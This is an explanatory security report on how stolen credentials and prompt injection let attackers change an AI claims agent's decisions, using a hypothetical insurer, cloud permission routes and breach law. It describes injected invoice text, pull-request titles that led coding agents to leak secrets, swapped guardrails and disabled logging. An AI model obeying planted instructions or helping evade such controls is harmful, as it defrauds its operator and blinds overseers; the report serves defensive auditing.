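# Stolen credentials and attacker influence over AI decisions

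## Credentials, and what an AI system's decisions depend on

A credential is anything that proves identity or permission to a computer system, such as a password, a key or a token. Organisations now let artificial intelligence (AI) systems approve payments, sort applications and answer customers. Credentials determine who may use those systems, who may alter them, and which records and accounts the systems may access. Anyone who steals a credential gains its permissions. Some stolen credentials let a thief read records or run up a bill, while others let the thief change what the system decides, often without altering the AI model.

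A hypothetical insurer receives 2,000 small claims a day. An AI agent, which is an AI model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as produce text, reads all of them. It decides 1,200 alone and passes the other 800 to employees with a summary. It approves 70% of the 1,200, or 840 claims, at an average of $180 each. The insurer therefore pays about $151,200 a day on claims that no employee has looked at.

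### The parts behind a decision

Whether a claim succeeds depends on more than the model. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six security agencies in five countries, divides an agent into a language model, external tools, external data, memory and planning workflows, along with the settings and privileges its operator gives it. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also includes guardrails and checkpoints where a person must approve an action.

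Suppose a customer of the insurer claims for a cracked phone. The insurer's software sends the model the claim and a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before any user's request. This prompt sets out when to approve, refuse or refer a claim. The agent looks up the customer's cover in the insurer's policy documents. These are its knowledge base, the documents or records that an AI system consults when it answers or decides. Its memory may hold notes from earlier claims, and its tools fetch the customer's record and issue the payment. Guardrails, filters or rules outside the model that block certain inputs, outputs or actions, stop any payment above a fixed limit. Workflow rules send some claims to an employee, whose judgement depends on what the agent's summary includes and omits.

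An attacker who wants the phone claim paid could therefore replace the model, but he could also edit one sentence of the system prompt, loosen a guardrail, rewrite the policy clause on phones, plant a false note in memory, tamper with the tool that fetches customer records, or change the workflow rule so that no employee sees the claim. Only the first of these alters the model, so engineers who tested the model in isolation would find nothing wrong after any of the others.

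### Passwords, keys and tokens

A password proves that a person owns an account, and it usually gives access to everything the account can do. Programs more often use an API key, a secret string that a program sends to use a service. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one program call another.) In *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind*, Winterford, Vakil and colleagues (2025) list several advantages of keys over passwords: an administrator can often limit what a key permits, set it to expire, and revoke it without disturbing the account. They add that in practice, keys tend to stay valid for a long time, and developers leave them in source code, logs and plain text files. They also found that any user of the same computer could read the default configuration files of three popular AI applications for developers.

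Keys are still the usual way to connect AI systems to other services. Winterford and colleagues found that 75% of third-party plugins for Microsoft Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security staff, supported API keys, 20% supported a username and password, and only 5% supported the more modern OAuth standard. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites a similar result for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. Of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, 53% relied on static keys or comparable personal tokens and 8.5% used OAuth. Winterford's team works at Okta, which sells identity software and has an interest in the comparison. Both counts show what a developer in a hurry is likely to find ready-made, but not what companies deploy.

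OAuth is the standard that lets a user authorize one service to act on their account at another without sharing a password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with sharing passwords. The outside service had to store the password, often in clear text, and gained far more access than it needed. The user could cut off one service only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too. A break-in at any one of these services exposed everything the password protected.

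One of the insurer's developers uses OAuth to connect a meeting-notes assistant, made by an outside company, to her work account. The assistant's maker has already registered with the provider of the insurer's mail and file storage, and holds a client secret that identifies the assistant. When the developer clicks "connect", the assistant redirects her browser to the provider's authorisation server, which checks logins and issues tokens. The redirect includes the scope the assistant wants, which is the list of actions a token permits, in this case reading mail and files. She logs in on the provider's own page, so the assistant never handles her password, then sees the request and consents. The server sends her browser back to the assistant with a temporary code, which the assistant exchanges, together with its client secret, for two strings.

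The first string is an access token, a credential, usually short-lived, that allows specified actions on a service. The assistant attaches it to every request for a message or file, and the server that holds the data checks that the token is valid and covers the action. According to Google's developer guide, a token for its calendar service does not give access to a user's contacts. The second string is a refresh token, which lasts longer. When the access token expires, the assistant sends the refresh token to the authorisation server to get a new access token without a new login. The developer consented once, perhaps months ago, and does not see these exchanges.

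OAuth allows narrow permissions but does not guarantee them. In the remote MCP servers that Winterford and colleagues assessed, an agent received the same level of access as the user who authorised it.

### Why a stolen token works

Most OAuth access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, with no further proof of identity. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, a companion standard with the same main title, show what a request looks like. It names the file or record wanted, then gives the word "Bearer" followed by the token. Nothing else in it identifies the sender, so a thief who copies the token into a request from another computer sends the server exactly what the meeting-notes assistant would have sent. The server checks that the token is genuine, unexpired and wide enough in scope, and the stolen token passes. API keys work for a thief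 in the same way. Engineers have designed stronger tokens that also require proof of a separate secret, but Ganesan notes that bearer tokens remain the default for MCP. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) would replace both 2012 documents, but it was still a draft in September 2026.

Expiry limits the damage from a stolen access token. In the sample that Jones and Hardt print, the token lasts 3,600 seconds, so a thief would have an hour at most. A refresh token removes that limit. Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, call refresh tokens an attractive target because they represent everything the user granted to the client and let a thief produce fresh access tokens. If the client can keep a secret of its own, as a company's server can, the authorisation server must accept the refresh token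 only from that client. A thief who found only the assistant's refresh token could not use it, but one who broke into the servers of the assistant's maker might well find the client secret stored close by. The developer cannot count on a new password to shut the thief out, since the standard permits providers to revoke refresh tokens after a password change but does not require them to.

Attackers can also steal the key a provider uses to sign its tokens, which lets them forge tokens without stealing any user's. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) describes a case in which attackers did this and took more than 60,000 emails from a single US government agency.

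Software that acts for an organisation rather than a particular user needs its own identity. Google calls this a service account. It belongs to an application, which proves its identity with a private key and receives access tokens without anyone having to consent. The identity's permissions make up its service role. The insurer's agent has a service role because it must read claims and issue payments all day with nobody logged in.

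### Usage access and configuration access

Usage access is permission to send requests to an AI system. Configuration access is permission to change how the system works, including its instructions, guardrails, knowledge base or tools. Six of the insurer's credentials illustrate the difference, although two of them grant neither kind of access.

| Credential | Holder | What it permits | Kind of access |
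|---|---|---|---|
| Customer login | A customer | Submitting that customer's claims | Usage |
| Model API key | The agent's software | Sending prompts to the model at the insurer's expense | Usage |
| Agent's service role | The agent | Reading claims and issuing payments | Neither: it carries the agent's own powers |
| Developer role | The insurer's developers | Editing the system prompt and guardrails | Configuration |
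| Connector token | Software that updates policy documents | Writing the policy documents that the agent consults | Configuration |
| Refresh token | The outside meeting-notes assistant | Reading a developer's mail and files | Neither, directly |

A thief with the customer login can file false claims in one customer's name, but the agent will judge each by its usual rules. The model API key lets him use a model at the insurer's expense, but his prompts run separately from the claims and don't affect them. The developer role is far more powerful, because one edited sentence in the system prompt applies to all 1,200 claims that the agent decides alone each day and keeps applying after he logs out.

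The connector token could easily be overlooked because its scope mentions documents but not AI, and whoever approved it may have thought of it as a filing tool. Yet the agent treats those documents as the authority on what the insurer covers, so anyone who can write to them can change its decisions. If an agent keeps notes from one conversation and consults them in the next, even someone with only usage access may be able to influence a later decision through what those notes record.

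A thief who has the agent's service role can skip the agent's decision altogether. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an attacker using a trusted agent's identity can carry out sensitive operations while bypassing the guardrails on the agent's behaviour. At the insurer, the thief could order payments directly, without the model processing a claim. The limit on payment size would protect the insurer only if the payment system enforced it, because the thief's orders would not pass through the agent's own software.

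The refresh token allows only reading, but developers' mail and files sometimes contain other credentials. Ganesan cites a survey that found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets on the public pages of GitHub, a code-hosting service, in 2025. If the developer once emailed a colleague the password to an account with the developer role, the thief can find that password and edit the system prompt. A credential's reach, meaning everything an attacker can read, use or change starting from it, can therefore extend well beyond its scope.

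### Credential theft and prompt injection

An attacker can also influence an agent without stealing credentials, through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text that a model reads to get the model to follow them. For example, a customer of the insurer might attach a repair invoice with a line in tiny print telling the agent to approve the claim in full. The customer needs only his own login. If the attack works, the agent makes the payment with its own valid service role.

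In *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, Li (2026) calls a system in this state a "hijacked authorized agent". He considers shared supercomputers, where researchers have begun to let agents diagnose failed jobs. An agent reading a log file from one project may find planted text that leads it to open another project's files. If the researcher belongs to both projects, the computer records only permitted activity by a legitimate account. Access controls establish what an account may do but contain no information about what the user asked for. Li's position paper does not report how often such an attack would work, but the gap he identifies exists regardless of the success rate. The insurer's access controls have the same gap. Its payment system can confirm that the agent may pay $180, but not whether the policy or the invoice's tiny print prompted the payment.

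The two attacks need different defences. Replacing every key and token at the insurer would not protect it against the invoice. A filter that caught every suspicious invoice would not hinder a thief who held the developer role, who could also switch the filter off.

Even so, either attack can lead to the other. Ganesan describes a 2026 incident in which injection led to credential theft. An attacker wrote instructions into the title of a pull request, a proposed change to a software project, and several coding agents read the title, followed the instructions and leaked secrets they could access. In an earlier case, from 2025, a planted message led an agent to copy the contents of private projects into a public one. The attacker obtained data but no credential, and the damage was wide because a single token covered every project the user could open. Ganesan chose his cases to illustrate different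 failures, so they show that these routes exist but not how common they are.

A stolen credential may instead give the thief permission to write. In 2025 and 2026, the Shai-Hulud worm stole developers' publishing tokens and used them to insert itself into software packages that other people already trusted. The worm spread through hostile code, but a thief could plant hostile instructions in the same way. A thief with the insurer's connector token could add a line to the policy documents telling the agent to approve any claim that contains a certain phrase. The agent would read that line in its own reference material, which a filter for customers' uploads would not check.

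## Distinguishing control over decisions from a data breach

A credential theft should be sorted by what it gives the attacker: data to read, computing to use, or decisions to change. The insurer's staff would probably start by asking which records the thief saw, but this is the wrong question for some credentials. A thief with the model API key sees no customer records, and one with the developer role may not bother to look at them. One credential can give an attacker more than one of these things, so the sorting has to follow the credential's reach and not only its scope.

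In computer security, confidentiality means that only people with permission can read information, and integrity means that information and systems stay as authorised people left them. A thief who copies customer records breaks confidentiality, but the records remain accurate and the insurer's agent goes on deciding claims as before. A thief who edits the system prompt breaks integrity, perhaps without reading anything about a customer. Stolen computing fits neither term well, because the thief is using a service at someone else's expense. If the model API key has a spending limit, though, his requests could still use it up and leave the agent unable to process claims.

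| | Reading data | Spending computing | Changing decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | The people in the records, and the organisation that held them | The account holder, who gets the bill | The organisation, or the people whose cases it decides |
| Whether harm continues | Copying stops when access stops, but criminals can use the copies for years | Only while the thief has a working key | For as long as the change stays in place, with or without the thief |
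| How it shows | Unusual downloads, or the data turning up for sale | A jump in usage, then in the bill | Decisions that look much like any others |
| What ends it | A new credential stops further copying; nothing recalls the copies | A new key, and removal of any keys the thief created | Reversing the change, as well as replacing the credential |

### AI token jacking

Criminals have turned the theft of AI computing into a trade. In August 2026, Unit 42, the research and incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described how it works in *Token Jacking*, drawing on cases the team had handled. The name can mislead, because the thieves usually steal an API key, not tokens. Tokens are the small chunks of text that a model reads or writes, and providers charge for each one. The stolen key lets the thieves use tokens on another customer's account.

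Many providers set no limit on an account's usage and bill for it at the end of a cycle, so a thief can spend heavily before the account holder sees the total. Thieves can also sell stolen keys to resellers known as transfer stations, which offer access to the leading models at a fraction of the official price, often on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao. A station's software forwards each customer's prompt to the provider under a real key, switching between keys. Operators could not offer these discounts if they paid full price for the computing, so many rely on stolen keys. Some keys are stolen through malware or phishing, others from badly secured file shares and code repositories, and more recently through poisoned software packages such as those that carried the Shai-Hulud worm.

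Unit 42 responded to cases in which attackers found exposed credentials and were using them in a transfer station within minutes, running up nearly $1 million in charges before anyone discovered and contained the theft. Victims have little chance of getting the money back from the provider. Okta, apparently referring to the same loss, attributes it to a single organisation. It also lists $600,000 in credits stolen from a company that tests AI and a $25,000 bill for one software architect. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026, *Business Standard*) reports a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which attackers made nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, or about 1,700 a second.

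These companies all sell protection against such thefts, and none of their figures measures how common the thefts are. Okta's researchers did examine one batch of stolen data, taken from 5,871 infected computers and released for free by a criminal channel on 2 August 2026. They found 24 API keys for AI services that still worked and far more session tokens, which keep a user logged in to a website, including 164 unexpired ones for Anthropic. A thief who replays a session token enters the account itself and may be able to read old conversations as well as use its computing.

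At the insurer, a thief who sold the model API key to a transfer station could run up an enormous bill without affecting any claims, and replacing the key would stop the misuse. Replacing it would not be enough if the thief had taken over a privileged developer account. Unit 42 found that attackers use such accounts to create more API keys, remove billing limits and switch off usage alerts and logging. Changing the account's password does not undo those changes. An account with those powers may well be able to edit a system prompt too, so an investigator looking into an unexpected bill should check what else the account could change.

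### The cost of each theft to the insurer

Suppose a thief gets a credential that can read the insurer's customer database and copies 50,000 records in one night. If letters, extra telephone staff and identity-theft protection cost the insurer $5 per customer, the total is $250,000. (The $5 is an assumption, and a real figure would depend on what the records contain.) A delay in noticing the theft leaves customers unwarned for longer but does not increase the number of records stolen.

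A different thief takes the developer role and adds one sentence to the system prompt, telling the agent to approve any phone claim whose description contains a certain phrase. On an ordinary day the agent refuses 360 of the 1,200 claims that it decides alone. The new sentence turns 24 of those refusals into payments of $180:

24 × $180 = $4,320 a day.

The agent now approves 864 claims a day instead of 840, so its approval rate rises from 70% to 72%. The insurer's daily spending on claims that no employee has looked at rises from $151,200 to $155,520, an increase of less than 3%. The loss grows by $4,320 a day, passes the $250,000 cost of the copied records on day 58, and reaches about $1.58 million if nobody notices for a year.

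So control over decisions is not always the most expensive outcome. The edited prompt would take 232 days to cost the insurer $1 million, and token jackers can run up nearly that much far sooner. But a large bill is easy to notice, while the payments caused by the edited prompt are harder to spot because each is the size of an average claim and comes from the system that normally pays claims.

The edit could instead make the agent refuse sound claims. If it refused 24 a day, the insurer would pay out $4,320 less, which would appear in its accounts as a small saving. The customers would bear the loss and would probably be the first to suspect a problem, if enough of them complained and someone at the insurer connected the complaints. A thief would gain no money but might want to damage the company or hurt a particular group of people. If the refused customers all had surnames from one country,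 the dollar total would be a poor measure of the harm.

### Why a new key leaves the decisions changed

The insurer's systems check the thief's credential only when he edits the prompt. The edited prompt is kept in the insurer's own storage, and the agent's software uses the agent's own valid credentials to load it for every claim. When the insurer cancels the stolen developer role and issues a new one, the thief can make no more edits, but the sentence he already added remains in the prompt.

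If the insurer discovers the theft on day 10 and replaces the credential that afternoon, it has already lost $43,200. If nobody compares the prompt with an earlier version until day 40, the agent pays out another $129,600. Three quarters of the total loss would then occur after the insurer had locked the thief out, and the access logs for those 30 days would show no activity by the thief.

The same applies to a false line in the policy documents or a planted note in the agent's memory, but not to every credential that can affect decisions. A thief with the agent's service role needs it for each payment he orders, so cancelling it stops him. It is therefore useful to ask whether a thief could use a stolen credential to write something that the agent will read later.

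Correcting the prompt affects only future claims. By day 40 the agent has wrongly paid 960 claims, worth $172,800, among the 34,560 it has approved on its own. The insurer still has to find them by reviewing past decisions, which is a separate job from repairing the system.

The organisation may also have to honour some of what the agent told people. *Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026), a study of how agents damage the organisations that deploy them, cites the Air Canada chatbot that offered a customer refund terms the airline had not authorised. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible in 2024. No attacker was involved in that case. A court would be unlikely to side with a claimant who knew the thief's secret phrase, but an honest customer who relied on an altered answer would have a better argument.

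### What the law covers

Breach-notification laws deal mainly with personal records, so they fit the 50,000 copied records much better than the edited prompt. Of the two laws considered here, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has the broader definition. Article 4(12) defines a personal data breach as a security failure that results in the "destruction, loss, alteration, unauthorised disclosure of, or access to, personal data" (European Data Protection Board [EDPB], 2025). Because the definition includes "alteration", it covers the integrity of data. A thief who changed the date on which a customer's cover began would cause a personal data breach even if he took nothing.

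The edited system prompt is a harder case because the prompt contains no personal data. However, it leads the agent to record "approved" for 24 claims a day that should be refused, and a decision about a named customer's claim is personal data. Whether the thief has altered that data is open to argument, because he caused the agent to write wrong entries rather than changing existing ones. On a narrow reading, the definition covers the integrity of the records but not of the instructions the agent applies to them. On a broader reading, the definition is met because a security failure has led to false records about identifiable people.

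The customers in the reversed version of the attack would have good reason to favour the broader reading. The EDPB lists financial loss, discrimination and limitation of rights among the harms a breach can cause, and a wrongly refused claimant might suffer any of them. According to the EDPB's *Personal data breaches*, organisations must document breaches, and its guidance explains which ones they must report to the authority within 72 hours and which they must also disclose to the people affected. An insurer that decides it has had no personal data breach does not have to meet the 72-hour deadline.

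California's breach-notification statute, Civil Code section 1798.82, is narrower. It applies when an unauthorised person acquires computerised data and thereby compromises the security, confidentiality or integrity of personal information. A loss of integrity is therefore not enough unless somebody has acquired data. If the 50,000 records that the first thief copied held information that the statute lists, such as a name with a Social Security number, the insurer would have to notify the Californians affected. The thief who only added a sentence to the prompt acquired no such information.

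The EU's AI Act addresses the problem more directly. Article 15(5), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting their vulnerabilities. The provision applies whether or not personal data is involved. Editing a prompt so that an agent pays false claims clearly alters the agent's outputs.

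It is less certain that a stolen key exploits a vulnerability of the system. The paragraph then names several AI-specific attacks, including tampering with training data and crafting inputs that cause a model to make mistakes, but does not list stealing a developer's login. However, a recital (an explanatory passage before the articles of an EU law), also reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that attackers may exploit weaknesses in the computing infrastructure beneath an AI system, and that providers should take this infrastructure into account. A key left in a public code repository could reasonably count as such a weakness, but it is harder to say the same of a password that an employee gave to a convincing caller. Lawyers and engineers sometimes use these terms differently. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025)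 tries to narrow the gap between the Act's terminology and that of machine-learning research.

Article 15(5) would probably not protect the insurer's customers in any case, because it covers only high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the insurance entry in the Act's list of high-risk uses covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, by the Irish law firm William Fry, notes that under the same draft a system used only for claims management falls outside that category. An agent that decides claims for cracked phones is well outside it. If the insurer also used the agent to set health premiums, the whole system would become high-risk, including the part that handles claims. A similar agent that a public authority used to grant or withdraw essential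 benefits would already be covered. Because the classification depends on what a system is for, two agents that are equally easy to tamper with could be subject to different legal requirements.

The requirement does not yet apply, even to high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already in service by then are exempt unless their designs later change significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way.

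### Whether this is only account takeover

People who have dealt with hacked accounts may see little new in the theft of AI credentials. An attacker steals a credential, the system treats him as its owner, and he does what the owner could have done. Unit 42 calls token jacking a new spin on "an old technique". In Entrepreneur India's *AI Token Jacking*, Raj Shastrakar, the head of Unit 42 in India, describes stolen credentials as a familiar problem to which AI has added a strong financial incentive. Okta classifies the thefts as account takeover and recommends measures such as spending caps, narrow scopes and short-lived tokens, none of which it considers unusual.

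The sceptic can add that changes outlasting a stolen password are also familiar. A thief who breaks into a mailbox may set up a rule that forwards copies of every message to him, and the rule keeps working after the owner changes the password. Attacks on integrity also predate AI. Twenty years ago, an intruder in an insurer's claims software could have raised the limit for automatic payment, and the software would have applied the new limit to every later claim.

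The sceptic is right about stolen computing, and the insurer should treat its model API key much as it would a key to rented servers. When a thief changes decisions, the sceptic is still right about the theft and most of the ways to prevent it, but finding out afterwards what the thief did is different.

In the older claims software, the payment limit was a number in a settings table or a line of code. Few people could change it, and an investigator knew where to look. Many of the agent's rules are written in prose and kept in several places, and a thief with the connector token could rewrite some of them. A planted sentence can read exactly like genuine insurance policy. An investigator with a good checklist for account takeover could cancel the credential, find no strange forwarding rules or new keys, and close the case without opening the policy documents. This difference from the older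 software is one of degree, but it determines whether the insurer loses $43,200 or $172,800.

An investigator also faces the gap that Li described between what an account may do and what its user asked for. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Direct Access*, tested whether attackers could get agents to use valuable resources for them without handing the resources over. For instance, an agent might refuse to reveal an API key but still use it to do an outsider's work. The researchers built 300 scenarios with three prompts each, ran them in simulated environments, and checked the agents' recorded actions rather than their replies. Average success rates across four models ranged from 70.0% to 89.6%. Success rates for attempts to obtain the resources directly were 62.4 to 84.0 percentage points lower.

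The attackers in those tests held no stolen credentials, so the success rates do not apply to a thief with the developer role. Zeng and colleagues also describe how hard such misuse is to spot, and that difficulty applies to the thief too, because a $180 payment for a cracked phone looks legitimate on its own.

Zhang and Jiang met a similar difficulty when they tested their own safety filter. It caught all 176 harmful requests in a standard set that covers crimes such as hacking and harassment, but only 4 of 27 attacks in which planted text turned an agent against its user. In some of the attacks it missed, the agent paid a plausible sum to the wrong person, and the filter had no record of whom the user had meant to pay. In the sceptic's favour, a general-purpose language model acting as the filter caught 62.7% of the harmful requests and 59.3% of the attacks. Zhang and Jiang therefore attribute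 the gap to rules written for particular tools, not to these attacks being inherently harder to recognise.

The disagreement with the sceptic is then about what an organisation does after a takeover. Its staff can safely keep calling the incident an account takeover if they already examine everything the stolen account could write to, including the documents an agent consults. But if they stop after replacing the credential, they will leave the thief's sentence in the prompt because they thought of the incident only as an account takeover.

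## Working out which credentials can change which decisions

An organisation can examine everything a stolen account could write to only if somebody knows what that is, and it is better to find out before an incident than during one. The insurer can do this in three steps. First, it lists every part that a claims decision depends on. Second, next to each part, it writes down every credential that can change it, including credentials that belong to software or to other companies. Third, it uses this list to identify the decisions each credential controls, and ranks the credentials by those decisions.

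In an ordinary access review, the reviewer starts with an account and asks whether its holder needs the access. The connector token would pass, because the software that updates the policy documents needs to write to them. A reviewer who starts with the phone claim soon reaches the policy documents and has to ask who can edit them and how an edit would change what the agent does.

The list of parts can start with the agent's configuration files. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. According to MITRE's *AI Agent Configuration*, these files define an agent's tools, its credentials for outside services, its system prompts and its behavioural settings. Attackers want the files for these contents, so the insurer should note who can read them as well as who can edit them.

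For the phone claim, the list contains the system prompt, the policy documents, the agent's memory, the tools that fetch customer records and issue payments, the guardrails, the workflow rules and the model. It should also include logs. No claim depends on them, but without them the insurer would struggle to find out which claims a thief had affected.

### The permission behind each part

Finding out who can change each part is easier on a platform that names every permission, such as Amazon Bedrock. Companies use Bedrock, which is part of Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), to build applications around AI models. In March 2026 The Hacker News published a study of Bedrock by Eli Shparaga, a researcher at the security company XM Cyber. His team looked for permissions that would let an attacker interfere with a Bedrock application and found eight routes, all through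 the settings, permissions and connections around the model. The table groups the main routes by the part they change.

| Part | Permission that changes it | What happens to decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Shared prompt | UpdatePrompt | Agents and workflows that load the prompt follow the new instructions |
| One agent's instructions and tools | UpdateAgent, with CreateAgentActionGroup for tools | That agent follows new instructions or gains a tool of the attacker's |
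| Guardrail | UpdateGuardrail or DeleteGuardrail | Inputs and outputs that the filter used to block get through |
| Workflow condition | UpdateFlow | Cases skip a check or an approval |
| Knowledge store | Login details for the database that holds it | The agent looks up false information and decides by it |
| Tool code | UpdateFunctionCode or PublishLayer | The agent receives false data, or its tool does something else |
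| Logs | PutModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration, or permission to delete log files | Decisions stay the same, but the record of them goes to the attacker or disappears |

At some points in a Bedrock workflow, a business rule determines where a case goes next, like the insurer's rule for sending some claims to an employee. A thief who rewrote that rule could stop employees from reviewing the agent's answers without changing how the agent judges claims.

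Knowledge needs two entries on the list because it exists in two places. The source is wherever employees keep the documents, such as a SharePoint library. The store is a database that holds an indexed copy for the agent to search. A false line in the source reaches the agent at the next update. A thief who can write to the store doesn't have to wait, and he leaves the original documents intact. An employee who opened the phone policy to check a strange decision would then see the correct text instead of the altered copy the agent used.

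Tools on Bedrock often run as Lambda functions, which are small programs on Amazon's servers. An attacker can replace a function's code or insert code into a library that it uses. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* adds that an attacker can alter a tool's parameters or its description. The description matters because a model reads it when choosing a tool.

The insurer has to ask who can replace a guardrail as well as who can edit it. In *Novel Bedrock Attack Techniques* (2026), Parizer and Peleg, researchers at the security company Varonis, describe a company whose policies accepted guardrails from any account in the organisation. They explain that an attacker could bypass the strict guardrails by using permissive ones from a different account. Somebody who checked only for edits to the production guardrail would miss this, because that guardrail would be unchanged.

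AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Bedrock* labels permissions by type, chiefly as read, write or list. The labels help because the permissions that change prompts, guardrails, workflows and logging settings are all labeled write, but they can also mislead. AWS labels InvokeAgent, the permission to send an agent a request, as read, although the agent may respond by paying a claim. It also labels GetKnowledgeBase as read, but XM Cyber found that an attacker with network access and access to stored credentials could use the reply to gain full administrative control of some outside knowledge stores.

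The Bedrock list also leaves out permissions that belong to other services. Replacing a tool's code requires a Lambda permission, and deleting log files requires permissions from Amazon's storage or logging services. An employee who searched the insurer's accounts for permissions with "bedrock" in the name would miss both.

AWS treats invoking an agent and updating it as separate permissions, so administrators can grant usage access without configuration access, but they don't always do so. One sample policy in the AWS documentation lets the same identity invoke agents and change which other agents they work with, across every resource in the account. AWS tells readers they can narrow the policy, but a developer in a hurry may paste it in unchanged. A key that the developer thinks of as a way to send requests would then also give configuration access.

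The names in the table will become outdated. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*, the original agent service closed to new customers on 30 July 2026, and AWS directs them to a successor called AgentCore. Existing agents and the permissions to update them still work. An insurer using AgentCore or another company's platform would list the same parts under different names.

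XM Cyber, which sells software for finding such paths, describes what an attacker could do with each permission but names no victims. MITRE's catalogue has a matching entry for changes to an agent's configuration. insidejob's *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, a page on a website that reproduces the catalogue, lists the technique as "Demonstrated", meaning in research or controlled environments. insidejob's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* lists that technique as "Realized", meaning that people have observed it in real attacks. The "Demonstrated" rating is weak evidence that attackers leave prompts alone, because an organisation that never compares its prompt with an earlier copy would have nothing to report.

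### How a shared prompt changes while the software stays the same

To change a rule in the code of older claims software, a programmer had to edit the code, build a new version and release it. Colleagues could object at each stage, and the release left a record. A company can handle a system prompt the same way by writing it into the code. But AWS lists this among the common problems with agents, because every change in behaviour then requires a full release and the company cannot adjust the agent separately.

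Many companies therefore keep prompts in a separate library. The insurer's software contains only an identifier for the prompt. When a claim arrives, the software requests the text with that identifier, adds the claim and sends both to the model. If a thief edits the text at two in the afternoon, the next claim to arrive goes to the model with his sentence in it. The software has the same code and version number as it had that morning, so a monitoring tool that watches for new releases has nothing to detect. (An alert on the library itself could catch the edit.)

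MITRE's *Modify AI Agent Configuration* notes that a configuration change outlasts any single agent and affects every agent that shares the configuration. If the insurer built a second agent for travel claims and gave it the same prompt, one edit to that prompt would change both agents.

Whether the effect is immediate, as XM Cyber describes it, depends on how the company has set up its software. AWS's *UpdatePrompt* specifies that an update changes the draft of a prompt. AWS's *Deploy a prompt to your application using versions in Prompt management* explains that a developer who is satisfied with the draft saves a numbered version, which is a snapshot for the live application to use. Later edits to the draft don't change that snapshot.

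Whether a thief's edit takes effect at once depends on which version of the prompt the insurer's software requests. According to AWS's *GetPrompt*, a program that doesn't name a version receives the current draft. If the insurer's software works this way, anyone who can edit the draft can change live decisions. If it requests version 7, the thief's sentence has no effect, at least until a developer improves something else in the draft and publishes it as version 8 without noticing the addition.

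To change a live Bedrock agent that uses fixed versions, a thief also needs the UpdateAgentAlias permission. Applications call the agent through an alias, a name that points to one version of it. According to AWS's *Deploy an agent*, a company must create an alias to deploy an agent and can later point it to a different version without changing the application, for instance to undo a bad update. A thief with UpdateAgentAlias can redirect the alias in the same way. The insurer should therefore record whether each credential lets its holder edit a prompt, and whether it lets them change which prompt the live agent loads.

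AgentCore works similarly. AWS's *Configuration bundles* describes a bundle as a fixed snapshot of the system prompt, model choice, tool descriptions and other settings. A company can change these settings without releasing new code. A request can carry a reference to one version of the bundle. For one common type of agent, AWS's *Use configuration bundles at runtime* recommends loading the prompt from the bundle before every call to the model, so a change takes effect without a restart.

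Companies can also split their traffic between two bundle versions to compare them. A thief who controlled the split could send only some claims to an altered prompt, so an employee who submitted a test claim might well get the genuine prompt.

### The insurer's six credentials in order

When the insurer's staff review the permissions, they find that two credentials allow more than their short descriptions suggested. The developer role, which they thought of as a way to edit the system prompt and guardrails, also lets its holder change the workflow rules and the logging settings. The agent uses its service role to save notes in its memory, as well as to read claims and issue payments.

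| Rank | Credential | What it can change | Decisions it controls | After the insurer cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer role | System prompt, guardrails, workflow rules, logging | All 2,000 claims a day | The changes remain |
| 2 | Connector token | Policy documents | Up to 2,000 claims a day, within the payment limit and workflow rules | The changes remain |
| 3 | Agent's service role | The agent's memory | Later claims from customers whose notes the thief alters; it can also pay without any decision | Payments stop, but the notes remain |
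| 4 | Refresh token | Nothing directly | None, unless the developer's mail or files contain another credential | Any credential the thief found still works |
| 5 | Customer login | Nothing directly, though the agent may make notes on what the thief submits | One customer's claims | The claims and notes remain |
| 6 | Model API key | Nothing | None, though heavy use could exhaust its limit and halt the agent | The misuse stops |

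The developer role comes first because it reaches the 800 claims that employees decide as well as the 1,200 that the agent decides alone. A thief can rewrite the instructions for the agent's summaries to sway any employee who doesn't notice the change, or change the workflow rule so that no claim goes to an employee. The agent would then decide all 2,000 claims. If it approved 70% of them at the usual average payout, the insurer would pay $252,000 a day on claims that nobody had looked at, up from $151,200. The real figure would probably be higher, because a company usually sends its larger and harder claims to people.

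The connector token can affect just as many claims, since the agent consults the policy documents for all of them. It ranks lower because a thief cannot use it to raise the payment limit or stop claims from going to employees. An employee who knows the phone policy well might also notice when a summary misstates it.

The service role is third because this ranking is based on control over decisions, but that placement is debatable. Its holder can order payments immediately, so a ranking by how quickly the insurer could lose money might put it first. If the agent files its notes by customer, a thief has to plant a note for each customer he wants to favour, while a single line in the policy documents applies to everyone.

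The refresh token's rank is provisional. It belongs at the top if the mail and files it opens contain the password to an account with the developer role. Somebody has to search them to find out, preferably before an attacker can.

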